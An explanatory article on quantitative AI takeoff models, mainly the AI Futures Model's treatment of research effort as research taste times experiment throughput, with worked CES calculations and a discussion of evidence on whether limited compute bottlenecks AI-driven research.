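# Modelling AI research progress as the quality of experiments times the number run

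## How takeoff models turn research effort into AI progress

Takeoff models are quantitative forecasts of how fast AI would improve once AI systems do a large share of AI research. They describe a feedback loop in which researchers find better algorithms, these algorithms yield more capable AI systems, and those systems speed up the search for the next algorithms. Depending on the model's inputs, the loop can lead to runaway progress within months or gradually die out.

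One family of these models treats research effort as the quality of the chosen experiments times the number a company runs per unit of time. The fullest version is the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by the team behind AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI development.

"Takeoff" means the period between AI that helps noticeably and AI that far surpasses people, but forecasters define its start and end differently. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. His simulations give a median of about three years. In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from an AI that matches the best human programmers while being much faster and cheaper, and end at superintelligence,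 an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Their median is about one year, assuming training compute stays fixed. The two medians don't contradict each other because they cover different intervals.

### Software efficiency and effective compute

A company can get a more capable AI system by training it with more computing power or by using better algorithms. Software efficiency, written S, measures improvements in algorithms by how much computation they save. If this year's methods reach the same level with half the computation the base year's methods needed, S has risen from 1 to 2. In Davidson's example, one unit of computation with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten units with 2020 software.

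The takeoff models measure AI capability by effective compute, E, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, S. A company that trains with ten times as many operations and software four times as efficient has forty times the effective compute.

How fast S has grown is uncertain. The documentation for *GATE* (2025), an economic model built by the research institute Epoch AI, cites studies in which the computation needed for a given benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months. That would multiply S by 1.7 to 2.5 each year. In 2023, Davidson found the historical data so noisy that he assumed a much longer doubling time of 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter most.

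A single number, S, may also be too simple. *GATE* acknowledges that S can't represent algorithmic improvements that pay off only in very large training runs. Neither Davidson nor Epoch treats the supply of training data as an input. Research affects the rest of a takeoff model only through S, so these simplifications affect all of the model's later results.

The models concentrate on software because its feedback is quick. A company can use a better algorithm on all the chips it already owns, but it has to wait for factories to make chips with a better design. Kokotajlo and Lifland restrict their forecast to software because companies can apply improved algorithms almost immediately. A company must still do some training before a software improvement shows up in an actual AI system. The AI Futures Project updated its AI Futures Model in August 2026 to account for this training, which lowered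 the model's estimated chance of very fast takeoffs.

### The growth equation

The link between research and S is a single equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

The left side is how fast software efficiency is rising at a given moment. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, which is easier to read:

growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β)

If β is zero, constant effort produces constant exponential growth. If β is positive, each doubling of S divides the growth rate from the same effort by 2^β, because researchers have already made the easy improvements. A company that wants steady growth then has to multiply its effort by 2^β each time S doubles. A negative β would mean that past discoveries make the next ones easier.

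Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. "Endogenous" means growth comes from research inside the model, and "semi" means research has to keep expanding for growth to continue. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain productivity in whole economies. *GATE* uses a slightly more general form of the same law, with an exponent φ in place of β and a second exponent that can discount large research budgets.

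Estimates of β vary widely. Davidson fitted his model to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brought about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. In the equation above, S^β is roughly proportional to total effort to date, so each doubling of that total yields about 1/β doublings of S, and Davidson's figure corresponds to a β of 0.8. The AI Futures Model's central setting in December 2025 was about 0.3, which is far more favourable to fast progress. The gap is partly due to how effort is measured. Davidson uses money spent, while the AI Futures Model uses a measure that already discounts additional coders and compute for diminishing returns, which leaves less of the difficulty for β to account for.

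None of this rests on strong data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed evidence on how research inputs translate into software efficiency. But leaving out the term for software gains getting harder to find is worse. The makers of the timelines model published with AI 2027 had assumed, without noticing, that these gains were not getting harder to find, so that a permanent doubling of research speed would double the growth rate forever. When they corrected this in December 2025, and also lowered their estimates of how much early AI systems speed up research, their central date for full coding automation became about two years later.

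### Selecting experiments and implementing them

The equation takes research effort as given, so working out how AI would change that effort requires a model of what AI researchers do.

Kokotajlo and Lifland sort the work into two activities. Experiment selection means coming up with ideas, deciding which to try first and working out what the results imply. Experiment implementation means writing the code, running the experiment and monitoring it.

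Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company that puts most of its chips into one big training run and divides the rest among its teams. Each team debugs an idea in tiny runs, tests it in a small training run about once a week, and passes the most promising ideas on to larger tests. While one team writes code or discusses its results, another team's experiments use the chips. If writing code took almost no time, the teams would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to run next. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that making coding a hundred times faster would speed up research as a whole only about fivefold.

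Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over implementation first, for two reasons. There is a great deal of human-written code to train on, and code is easy to check with tests, which also lets companies generate more training data automatically. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a research idea will contribute substantially to the field. They suggest training models on tasks such as predicting the result of an experiment before it runs, or naming the most promising breakthroughs since the model's training data ended, but concede that reliable answers to learn from would be hard to get. They also pointed out in April 2025 that the AI systems of the day helped more with coding than with choosing experiments.

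Coding and research taste overlap. Monitoring a run counts as implementation, but stopping it early because it has plainly failed requires a judgement about what a result means. The two skills could be ends of one spectrum, from small tasks with quick feedback to large ones with slow feedback. If so, AI would move gradually along the spectrum, and a model that treats the two as separate skills would exaggerate the gap between them.

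### Research effort as a product

The AI Futures Model turns the two activities into two factors:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research taste is the value a company gets from each experiment through choosing directions, selecting experiments and interpreting results. The median researcher at the leading AI company is assigned a taste of 1, so a taste of 1.5 means getting 50% more value from each experiment. Experiment throughput is the rate at which the company runs experiments. It depends on coding labour and experiment compute, which is the computing power used for research experiments rather than for final training runs or running AI workers.

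The product is hard to dispute as accounting, since value per experiment times experiments per month is value per month. Modelling the two factors independently adds a substantive assumption, that choosing better experiments never changes how many a company can run.

Suppose a company starts with throughput and taste both at 1. It doubles its throughput by buying chips and better coding tools, while its taste improves by half. Research effort is now 2 × 1.5 = 3. If S has not yet changed, the growth rate of software efficiency has tripled.

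As S rises, the growth rate falls if nothing else changes. With Davidson's β of 0.8, one doubling of S lowers the growth rate from 3 times the original to about 1.7 times, and it returns to the original once S has roughly quadrupled. With a β of 0.3, one doubling lowers it only to 2.4 times, and S has to rise about 39-fold before it returns to the original. If software efficiency was doubling once a year to begin with, the return takes about fourteen months in the first case and a little over three years in the second. A one-off improvement in research therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. For the faster growth to last or increase, taste or throughput has to keep rising as S rises, so whether progress accelerates depends on whether AI can raise them fast enough.

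In the equation, doubling taste raises S as much as doubling throughput does, but the two face different limits. When a shortage of chips limits the gains from faster coding, a company can still benefit from choosing its experiments better. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected sharply diminishing returns without better selection, because hardware is limited and experiments take time, so they considered it important to forecast how far AI could surpass people at choosing experiments.

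### The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher

Two milestones mark the points at which AI takes over each kind of work. One is the automated coder, an AI that can replace all of an AI company's human coders. Under the AI Futures Model's definition, an AI qualifies if, given 5% of a present-day company's compute, it could do the company's coding without human coders as fast as the human coders could without any AI.

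A superhuman AI researcher also matches the company's best human researcher in research taste. In a present-day company, its taste would be as good as that of a human staff who all matched the top researcher. Once such an AI exists, AI research is fully automated.

AI 2027 defined its milestones more strictly. Its "superhuman coder" had to be efficient enough that 5% of the company's compute could run thirty times as many copies as the company has human researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. Its superhuman AI researcher had to meet the same multiples across the whole research job. An automated coder can be far less efficient, so forecast dates for the two coding milestones aren't interchangeable. The AI Futures Project also changed its forecasting method in August 2026. It now combines three ways of estimating when the automated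 coder will arrive, and each forecaster chooses the weights.

Research taste matters most in the gap between the milestones, because code is no longer scarce and people still choose better experiments than the AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that there would be no gap, partly because people have been bad at guessing which skills will prove hard for machines. If there is a gap, their median estimate was that human researchers would need four years to cross it without AI help or growth in training compute. With AI help, it would take much less calendar time.

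### Earlier models without a selection factor

The division into taste and throughput is recent. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 instead divides research into many tasks and lets AI take over a growing share of them. If AI performs half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the output of each. If AI also does its own half in abundance, total output rises further, but the remaining human tasks limit the increase to about eightfold on Davidson's assumptions. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* applies the same kind of formula to ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. For software research, the formula uses compute for experiments in place of machines and equipment. It has no separate term for the quality of experiments, so if a researcher picked experiments twice as fruitful, the improvement could only be counted as additional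 labour on some of the tasks.

*GATE* models research even more simply, using total investment in dollars as the input. The tasks that AI gradually automates are those of the wider economy. Epoch chose dollars to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, and users who believe that human researchers are a bottleneck can lower an exponent to get more cautious results. This works for studying the economy, but it counts a dollar the same whether it funds a brilliant experiment or a pointless one.

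*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, offers a more direct rival. In its model, software progress depends on cognitive labour and compute for experiments, again with no factor for selection. The model uses one parameter for diminishing returns, which reflects both how much harder improvements become to find and how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. It therefore treats smarter AI as a larger workforce. The developers of the AI Futures Model find this an unnatural way to measure what a better researcher contributes, and they expect taste to be the main driver of any intelligence explosion that software alone could produce.

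AI 2027 was the turning point because Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated skill at selecting experiments separately from other factors, covering both how much human researchers differ in it and how far AI could exceed them. They still combined these estimates with other guesses into an overall speedup for each milestone. The AI Futures Model replaced that procedure by explicitly multiplying the quality of experiments by the number run, so anyone can change one factor and see how the forecast changes.

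METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats research taste and software engineering as one skill. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, accepts that a complex model can be more accurate, but objects that it can also be harder to understand and more sensitive to its assumptions. In the AI Futures Model, changing a single parameter for whether the length of task AI can handle grows faster than exponentially could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This sensitivity is a serious objection to the model's dates. But a model that merges the two skills can't represent a company that has all the code it wants and too few good ideas for experiments, which is the situation the AI Futures Model predicts between its two milestones.

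## Experiment throughput: how coding labour and compute combine

AI raises a company's experiment throughput by adding coding labour. The AI Futures Model estimates which coding tasks AI can do, adds up the labour of people and AI systems, and combines that labour with experiment compute.

The parameter values below date from December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) warns that only some of the model's values rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Lifland and Kokotajlo each have their own set. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) announced that the model's website now defaults to Kokotajlo's values instead of Lifland's, which changes the forecast visitors see first but not the formula.

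### The share of coding tasks AI can do

The model treats a company's coding as a continuous range of tasks, each of which AI systems can do once their effective compute passes that task's threshold. The share of tasks they can do is an S-shaped (logistic) function of the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in effective compute is an equal step along the curve's horizontal axis. If one tenfold increase took AI from 10% of tasks to 50%, the next would take it to 90%.

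Two estimates determine the curve. The first is how much AI helps with coding today. The second is the effective compute at which AI can do all of the coding, which is the automated coder milestone. In December 2025, before they added other methods, the developers estimated this compute by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the coding tasks an AI system can complete. If the milestone requires more effective compute, the curve is also flatter, so AI takes over coding more gradually.

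One of the developers, replying to comments on the December post, called this a standard way for economists to model automation but not necessarily a good one. The developer thought it would be more accurate to model how people delegate work to AI agents and review the results, but the team did not finish a version of that in time.

### Adding human and AI labour

For each task, the model adds the two kinds of labour:

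labour on a task = human labour + AI efficiency × compute for AI coders

AI efficiency is zero until AI passes the task's threshold. It then starts at an initial value and grows as a power of how far effective compute has risen past the threshold, so AI keeps getting more productive at tasks it can already do. Because human and AI labour add together, enough AI labour can completely replace people on that task.

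Labour on one task is a poor replacement for labour on another. A company that can write training code instantly still needs someone to find out why a run crashed. The model represents this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which economists use to describe how well one input can stand in for another. For two equally important tasks, with amounts of labour A and B, it looks like this:

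total labour = (½·A^ρ + ½·B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how well A and B substitute for each other. If ρ is 1, the function is an ordinary average, and doubling A makes up for losing B. If ρ is negative, a large A makes A^ρ small, so the abundant labour adds almost nothing to the sum and the scarce labour determines the total. The model uses a ρ of −2 for coding tasks, so unlimited labour on one of the two tasks raises the total by only 41%.

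The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), or one third for coding tasks. If one kind of labour became 1% more expensive relative to the other, a company would use about a third of a percent less of it relative to the other.

A company can move its people to the tasks AI can't do, and the model assumes it divides both people and AI compute optimally among tasks. Suppose AI does half the tasks in unlimited quantity. People then put twice as much labour into each remaining task, and total coding labour rises about 2.8-fold. Davidson's assumptions gave about an eightfold increase in the same situation, so unautomated tasks limit total coding labour considerably more in the AI Futures Model.

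More generally, if AI supplies unlimited labour for a share f of the tasks, coding labour rises by a factor of (1−f)^(−1.5). The largest gains come when few tasks remain for people. The factor is about 32 with 90% of tasks automated and 1,000 with 99%.

These figures are upper limits, because AI labour is never unlimited. An automated coder that barely meets its definition can do every coding task, but on 5% of a present-day company's compute it produces no more than the human coders did without AI. Full automation removes the limit set by tasks that only humans can do, but coding labour still has to grow after that, through more efficient AI or more compute to run it on.

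The share of tasks AI can do is also different from the share of code it writes. A commenter on the December post relays an estimate that AI wrote more than 70% of Anthropic's code by October 2025, most of it low-value. If AI had been able to do 70% of tasks, the formula would allow up to six times the coding labour, but the model's median for the start of 2026 was 1.8 times.

In a July 2026 note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) lists reasons why the amount of code can overstate useful output. AI code might be more than twice as verbose for the same function. AI might also speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. The model covers a fixed set of tasks, which leaves out this extra work, so anyone checking its estimates against company data would first have to discount the data for it.

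### More coders and faster coders

Ten programmers finish a project less than ten times as fast as one, because they have to divide the work, wait for each other and fix conflicts between their changes. The model accounts for this by raising total coding labour to a power of about 0.5, roughly its square root. A hundred times as many coders therefore count about as much as the original coders working ten times as fast.

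This is why the developers distinguish parallel coding uplift, which compares AI's help to hiring more coders, from serial coding uplift, which compares it to speeding up existing coders. A parallel uplift of 1.8 is a serial uplift of only about 1.3. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, serial uplift reaches about 10 in May 2030, equivalent to having a hundred times as many coders. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the estimate of current uplift because AI had improved since the previous estimate.

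The square root probably understates the benefit of AI's speed. The formula has a single quantity for AI labour on each task, so ten copies of an AI count the same as one copy working ten times as fast. AI 2027's superhuman coder had both advantages. It was as productive as thirty copies of each of the company's coders would be if every copy were as skilled as the company's best coder and worked thirty times as fast. Treating all of this as parallel labour gives 900 times the labour and a serial uplift of √900, or 30. Applying the square root only to the number of copies gives a serial uplift of 30 × √30, or about 164.

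A commenter objected that AI copies might also coordinate better than people do, and a developer agreed that the model should ideally have different penalties for AI and human labour.

### Combining coding labour with compute

Returns to experiment compute diminish less steeply. The model raises compute to a power of about 0.65, so ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. One reason to expect diminishing returns is that experiments run at the same time can't build on each other's results.

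A second CES function combines the discounted quantities into experiment throughput, X:

X = (α·C^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both after their discounts. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The median ρ is about −0.155, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so coding labour and compute substitute for each other much better than coding tasks do.

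If ρ is even slightly negative, adding coding labour alone can raise throughput only up to a limit. As L grows, L^ρ approaches zero and throughput approaches α^(1/ρ) times C. If ρ were exactly zero, each doubling of coding labour would raise throughput by the same percentage, without limit.

The ceiling represents a common objection to forecasts of runaway AI progress. As *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* summarises it, machine learning is an empirical field, experiments need compute, and past some point having more AI systems write the code for them makes no difference. The essay argues, however, that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest.

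Some models leave labour out. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), research depends on experiment compute alone, which corresponds to setting α to 1. Automating all coding would then have no effect on research, and halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizon.

### Two hypothetical questions

No company has ever had unlimited coders, so nobody can measure α and ρ directly. The developers infer them from guesses, such as how many times faster research would go with unlimited coding labour and today's compute, or how much it would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute.

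Call the answer to the first question M. Since unlimited labour gives a throughput of α^(1/ρ), α has to equal M^ρ. The answer to the second question, the fraction of throughput that remains, has to equal

(α·10^(−0.65ρ) + 1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With α replaced by M^ρ, only ρ is unknown, and a computer can solve for it.

The developers' 90% interval for M runs from 2 to 201. If M is near 2, coding is a minor part of research and AI can do little by taking it over, whereas a value near 201 means that research is limited mainly by coding. The geometric mean of the two endpoints is about 20.

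If the answer for unlimited coders is 20 and a tenth of the compute leaves 0.37 of the throughput, then ρ is −0.155 and α is 0.63. If a tenth of the compute instead leaves half the throughput, ρ is −0.3 and α is 0.41. Extra coders are worth more in the second case, where 900 times the coders gives 4.9 times the throughput instead of 2.9. The lower ρ makes coders and compute harder to substitute, which alone would make extra coders worth less, but the lower weight on compute, α, more than offsets this. So ρ can't be compared between models without looking at α as well.

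### A worked example

Suppose α is 0.63 and C, L and throughput all start at 1. The company then gets thirty times as many coders but no more compute.

The square root of 30 is 5.5, so L rises from 1 to 5.5. Raising 5.5 to the power −0.155 gives 0.77. Multiplying by labour's weight of 0.37 gives 0.28, and adding 0.63 for compute gives 0.91. Raising that sum to the power 1/ρ, or −6.45, gives a throughput of about 1.8.

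| Change from the starting point | Amount after discount | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times the coding labour | L = 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 900 times the coding labour | L = 30 | 2.9 |
| 1 million times the coding labour | L = 1,000 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited coding labour | no limit | 20 |
| 10 times the compute | C = 4.5 | 2.5 |
| A tenth of the compute | C = 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 10 times both | L = 3.2, C = 4.5 | 3.9 |

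Ten times the compute raises the company's experiment throughput more than thirty times as many coders would. Even ten times as much of both gives less than four times the throughput, because of the two discounts.

The formula also approaches its ceiling of 20 very slowly. Multiplying coding labour by a million gets less than a third of the way there, and getting halfway takes about two billion times the labour. This makes the question about unlimited labour hard to answer. Someone might imagine a company with plenty of excellent AI coders and guess that research would go twenty times faster, but the formula gives a far smaller speedup for any realistic number of coders. If people answer this way, the fitted function understates what AI coding can do.

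The illustration does agree with some of the developers' other estimates. A parallel coding uplift of 1.8 gives a throughput of 1.1, and Lifland's median estimate in December 2025 was that AI was making software research 1.1 times as fast. A serial uplift of 100, meaning coding is a hundred times faster, gives a throughput of about 3.9. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed in April 2025 that coding this fast would speed up research about fivefold.

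METR's July 2026 note is more optimistic about labour, with a guess that research as a whole would go twice as fast once researcher uplift reached about 3.5. If that means each researcher works 3.5 times as fast, the illustration gives a speedup of only 1.5, and a doubling takes a serial uplift of about 8. Matching METR's guess with the same ρ would require M to be around 260, above the developers' 90% interval. The comparison is not exact because researchers do more than write code. AI that helped them choose experiments would add to the speedup without raising throughput.

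How much this matters depends on M, which remains the model's weak point. With ρ held at −0.155, multiplying coding labour by 900 gives a throughput of 1.3 if M is 2 and 5.4 if M is 201. According to a summary of the model's sensitivity analysis in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, an unfavourable value for either M or the slowdown from losing compute could stretch the time from automated coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years.

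Including experiment compute also delays the earlier milestones. The timelines model published with AI 2027 counted only labour as an input to software progress. Adding experiment compute made the forecast date for AI 2027's superhuman coder about a year later. Lower forecasts of how fast the leading company's compute and workforce would grow delayed it by about another year.

### Fixed shares of compute

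A chip running an experiment can't also run an AI coder or help train the next frontier model. The AI Futures Model gives each of these uses a fixed percentage of the company's compute. A real company would presumably change the split, for instance by moving chips to experiments once it had more coding labour than it could use.

One of the developers conceded that the fixed shares are probably not the best ones and described a test of how many chips the experiments would have to gain to keep research effort the same if the AI coders lost one. In the best split, that number is always one, since otherwise the company could increase research effort by moving chips. The developer expected the model to fail this test.

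The worked example suggests that the share of compute given to experiments should rise as AI coding labour grows. If AI does all the coding and there is 900 times as much of it as at the start, 1% more experiment compute raises throughput by about 0.48%, while 1% more compute for AI coders raises it by about 0.13%. The best split would then give experiments almost four times as much compute as coders. At the starting amount of coding labour, again with AI doing all the coding, the best ratio would be only a little over two to one.

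Training makes the problem harder because it is unclear what "best" means. If a company wants the highest possible effective compute at the end of the year, it should spend everything on experiments until some date, then switch everything to training. Real companies don't plan around a single deadline. A model that chose the split at each moment would also be harder to solve, and the developers gave it low priority because they expected it to change the results less than other improvements.

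That seems right for throughput. In the illustration, doubling experiment compute by taking chips from training raises throughput by about a third but shrinks the training run. The uncertainty about M has a much larger effect.

### Beyond the range of the estimates

The questions used to estimate α and ρ are about today's human researchers suddenly getting more coders or less compute. The model then applies the answers to companies where AI does all the coding and eventually all the research. A commenter on the December post doubted that the same function holds at such extremes, because a superhuman AI researcher might learn to run each experiment with less compute.

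With a vast supply of AI labour, a company could also shift to research that needs a lot of thinking and coding but few chips. The formula leaves out this shift because it keeps α constant. Lifland gave the possibility of such a shift as one of his main reasons for expecting a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts.

The formula also omits factors that would slow research down. One is the time spent waiting for results. An experiment can take weeks however many chips and coders a company has, and the next one may depend on its result. Kokotajlo listed such limits on serial speed among the things he wanted to think about more. Another is the growth of frontier models. If researchers have to test ideas on larger models to learn whether they work at the frontier, each experiment needs more compute, and a company whose chips double every year might run no more experiments than before.

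## How far limited compute holds research back

The ceiling in the throughput formula depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce experiment compute. The evidence on this consists of a few small polls, one statistical study of AI companies and many arguments.

### What researchers guess

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls on how much faster research would go with ten times the compute. On Twitter, the median of 185 answers was towards the upper end of the range from 1.2 to 2 times normal speed. On Slack, the median answer from six AI safety researchers was 1.18 times. These six also estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. Their median answer was 0.6 times normal speed, with individual answers from 0.2 to 1.

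The only figure for scarce compute came from six people, and Kokotajlo and Lifland doubted that it applied to frontier companies, whose research uses more compute. They lowered it to 0.4. Researchers who work thirty times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time, so Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from 0.4 to that level and estimated that research would run at 22% of normal speed. Thirty times 22% gives a speedup of about 7.

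If every tenfold cut in compute left 40% of the speed, a thirtieth of the compute would leave about 26%, for a speedup of nearly 8. A figure below 26% implies that each further cut hurts more than the last, as in a CES function with a negative ρ. The worked example in the previous section gives 23%. Lowering the speed left by a tenfold cut from 60% to 40% matters far more. If every tenfold cut left 60%, a thirtieth of the compute would leave 47% and the speedup would be 14, so one judgement about six people's answers roughly halves the result.

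People also find it hard to answer such questions consistently. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of frontier AI companies. The interviewees imagined thirty AI copies of each colleague, all working thirty times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Their estimates of how much this would speed up overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. But their estimates of the separate benefits, such as catching bugs before a run or using smaller experiments, multiplied to about 14.

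### An estimate from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at what AI companies buy instead. Suppose computing gets cheaper while wages stay the same. A company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, the ratio will hardly change. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES function implies

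ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is below 1, as it is at the AI Futures Model's median of 0.87, the two are complements, and there is a ceiling on how much extra labour can help when compute is fixed. There is no ceiling if σ is above 1, because labour can then substitute for compute.

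Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They gave each company its own constant. Headcounts came from the data provider PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages came from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company probably had at the time.

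Whitfill and Wu had no time series for research compute. The news outlet The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company and every year.

They estimated σ in two ways. The raw-compute version uses the equation above. The frontier-experiments version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. This substitution adds training compute to the regression as a control.

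| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

With raw compute, labour and compute look like strong substitutes. With frontier experiments, σ is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing unless the number of experiments grows with it. (The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, so the minus signs are presumably noise.)

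Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, which overstates how robust the raw-compute version is. Changing how they calculate compute prices lowers its σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is close to the AI Futures Model's value and below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't rule out complements either.

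### Why the size of frontier models changes the answer

Over the decade, a unit of computation became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. In the raw-compute version, this pattern is consistent with companies substituting compute for labour.

The largest models grew faster than computation got cheaper. Suppose a dollar buys ten times as much computation as before, while the largest training run has become a hundred times larger. An experiment at 1% of frontier scale then costs ten times as much. If companies keep running as many of these experiments per employee despite the higher price, labour is evidently a poor replacement for them. The same purchases can therefore suggest that labour and computation are substitutes or complements, depending on whether researchers need computation in general or experiments near the frontier.

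Whitfill and Wu note that controlling for training compute shouldn't change σ if the raw-compute version is correct, but it changes σ a great deal. This counts against the raw-compute version but doesn't show that the frontier-experiments version is right. Because they set research compute at a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the frontier-experiments regression. Once the regression controls for training compute, research compute can't vary independently, and the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with prices. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but much of that fit comes from comparing training compute with itself.

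The fixed third is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That ratio is nine to one, compared with one to three in Whitfill and Wu's data for the same company and year. Part of the gap may come from what counts as training. An error of the same factor every year would leave the estimate of σ unchanged, but a ratio that drifted over the decade could distort both versions. Whitfill and Wu warn that such drift could make the frontier-experiments estimate badly wrong, because it in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

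Which version is right affects whether progress could accelerate without limit. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can fully replace human researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, runaway progress is possible as long as the returns to research effort outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If σ is below 1, compute caps research effort, and runaway progress would require past discoveries to make later ones easier (a negative β). They find this implausible because it would mean that a constant human workforce is enough for runaway growth.

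That conclusion doesn't carry over to the AI Futures Model, even though its σ is below 1. Its ceiling applies only to throughput, which is multiplied by research taste outside the CES function. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equally skilled and don't model taste separately. They think labour might replace compute partly because people can choose and design experiments more carefully, which the AI Futures Model would mostly count as taste. A σ estimated from company budgets may therefore reflect both throughput and taste, so using 2.58 in the throughput formula while also adding rising taste could count the same gain twice.

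### Davidson's case against an early bottleneck

Davidson wrote *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* in reply to critics who took ρ from studies of other industries. Epoch had cited an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If labour and compute have equal weight, as Davidson assumes, that value limits AI software progress to about six times today's pace, however many AI researchers a company has. The limit is 2 times today's pace at a ρ of −1, 32 times at −0.2 and about 1,000 times at −0.1.

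Davidson thinks a limit below 10 is implausible, and is doubtful even about 30. He imagines a company with unlimited, extremely capable labour but only today's chips. It could optimise every part of its software, stop each experiment as soon as the result was clear, and find ways to learn from smaller experiments. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so he sees little reason to expect ρ to be the same for AI research as for the factory.

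He also objects that the industrial estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour many thousands of times. Most of the estimates also measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, companies reorganise to use whatever has become abundant, and economists find values of ρ closer to zero. Davidson suggests that fast AI workers could reorganise a research programme within days or weeks.

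Davidson's argument about experiments is more specific to AI. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same number of chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of these because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against an extreme compute bottleneck but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because the research workforce grew over the same period and could have made up for the lost experiments.

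Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would do little to slow research until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. His formula suggests that the slowdown could begin earlier. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousand times the labour makes progress 32 times as fast if ρ is 0, but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He says he put the essay together quickly.

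### Are compute and labour balanced today?

The limits of 6 and 32 assume that a company now has about as much compute as its staff can use, and about as many staff as its compute can support. A commenter on Davidson's essay argued that nothing justifies this starting point. Suppose the world's only AI researcher were Bob, who thinks at a tenth of a typical employee's speed but has all of today's chips. Bob could apply the same formula with the same ρ and conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only a few times faster, even though real companies already work far faster than he does.

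The commenter also argued from history that over 13 years, compute for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold, and the number of people doing frontier research perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, one should by now be such a bottleneck that adding more of the other would achieve almost nothing. Another reader objected that relative prices had also changed by orders of magnitude, so quantities alone can't show how well one substitutes for the other. Whitfill and Wu compare quantities with prices for this reason.

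Davidson accepted the historical argument against the simple version of the formula, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. He defended the assumption that labour and compute are roughly balanced, arguing that both must still be valuable because companies pay very high salaries for top researchers and researchers keep asking for more compute. He also thought that a version based on near-frontier experiments fits the history better. The number of these experiments has perhaps fallen slightly in a decade, while labour, discounted for duplicated work, may have grown only tenfold. On those figures, extra labour would still be useful even if ρ were −0.4.

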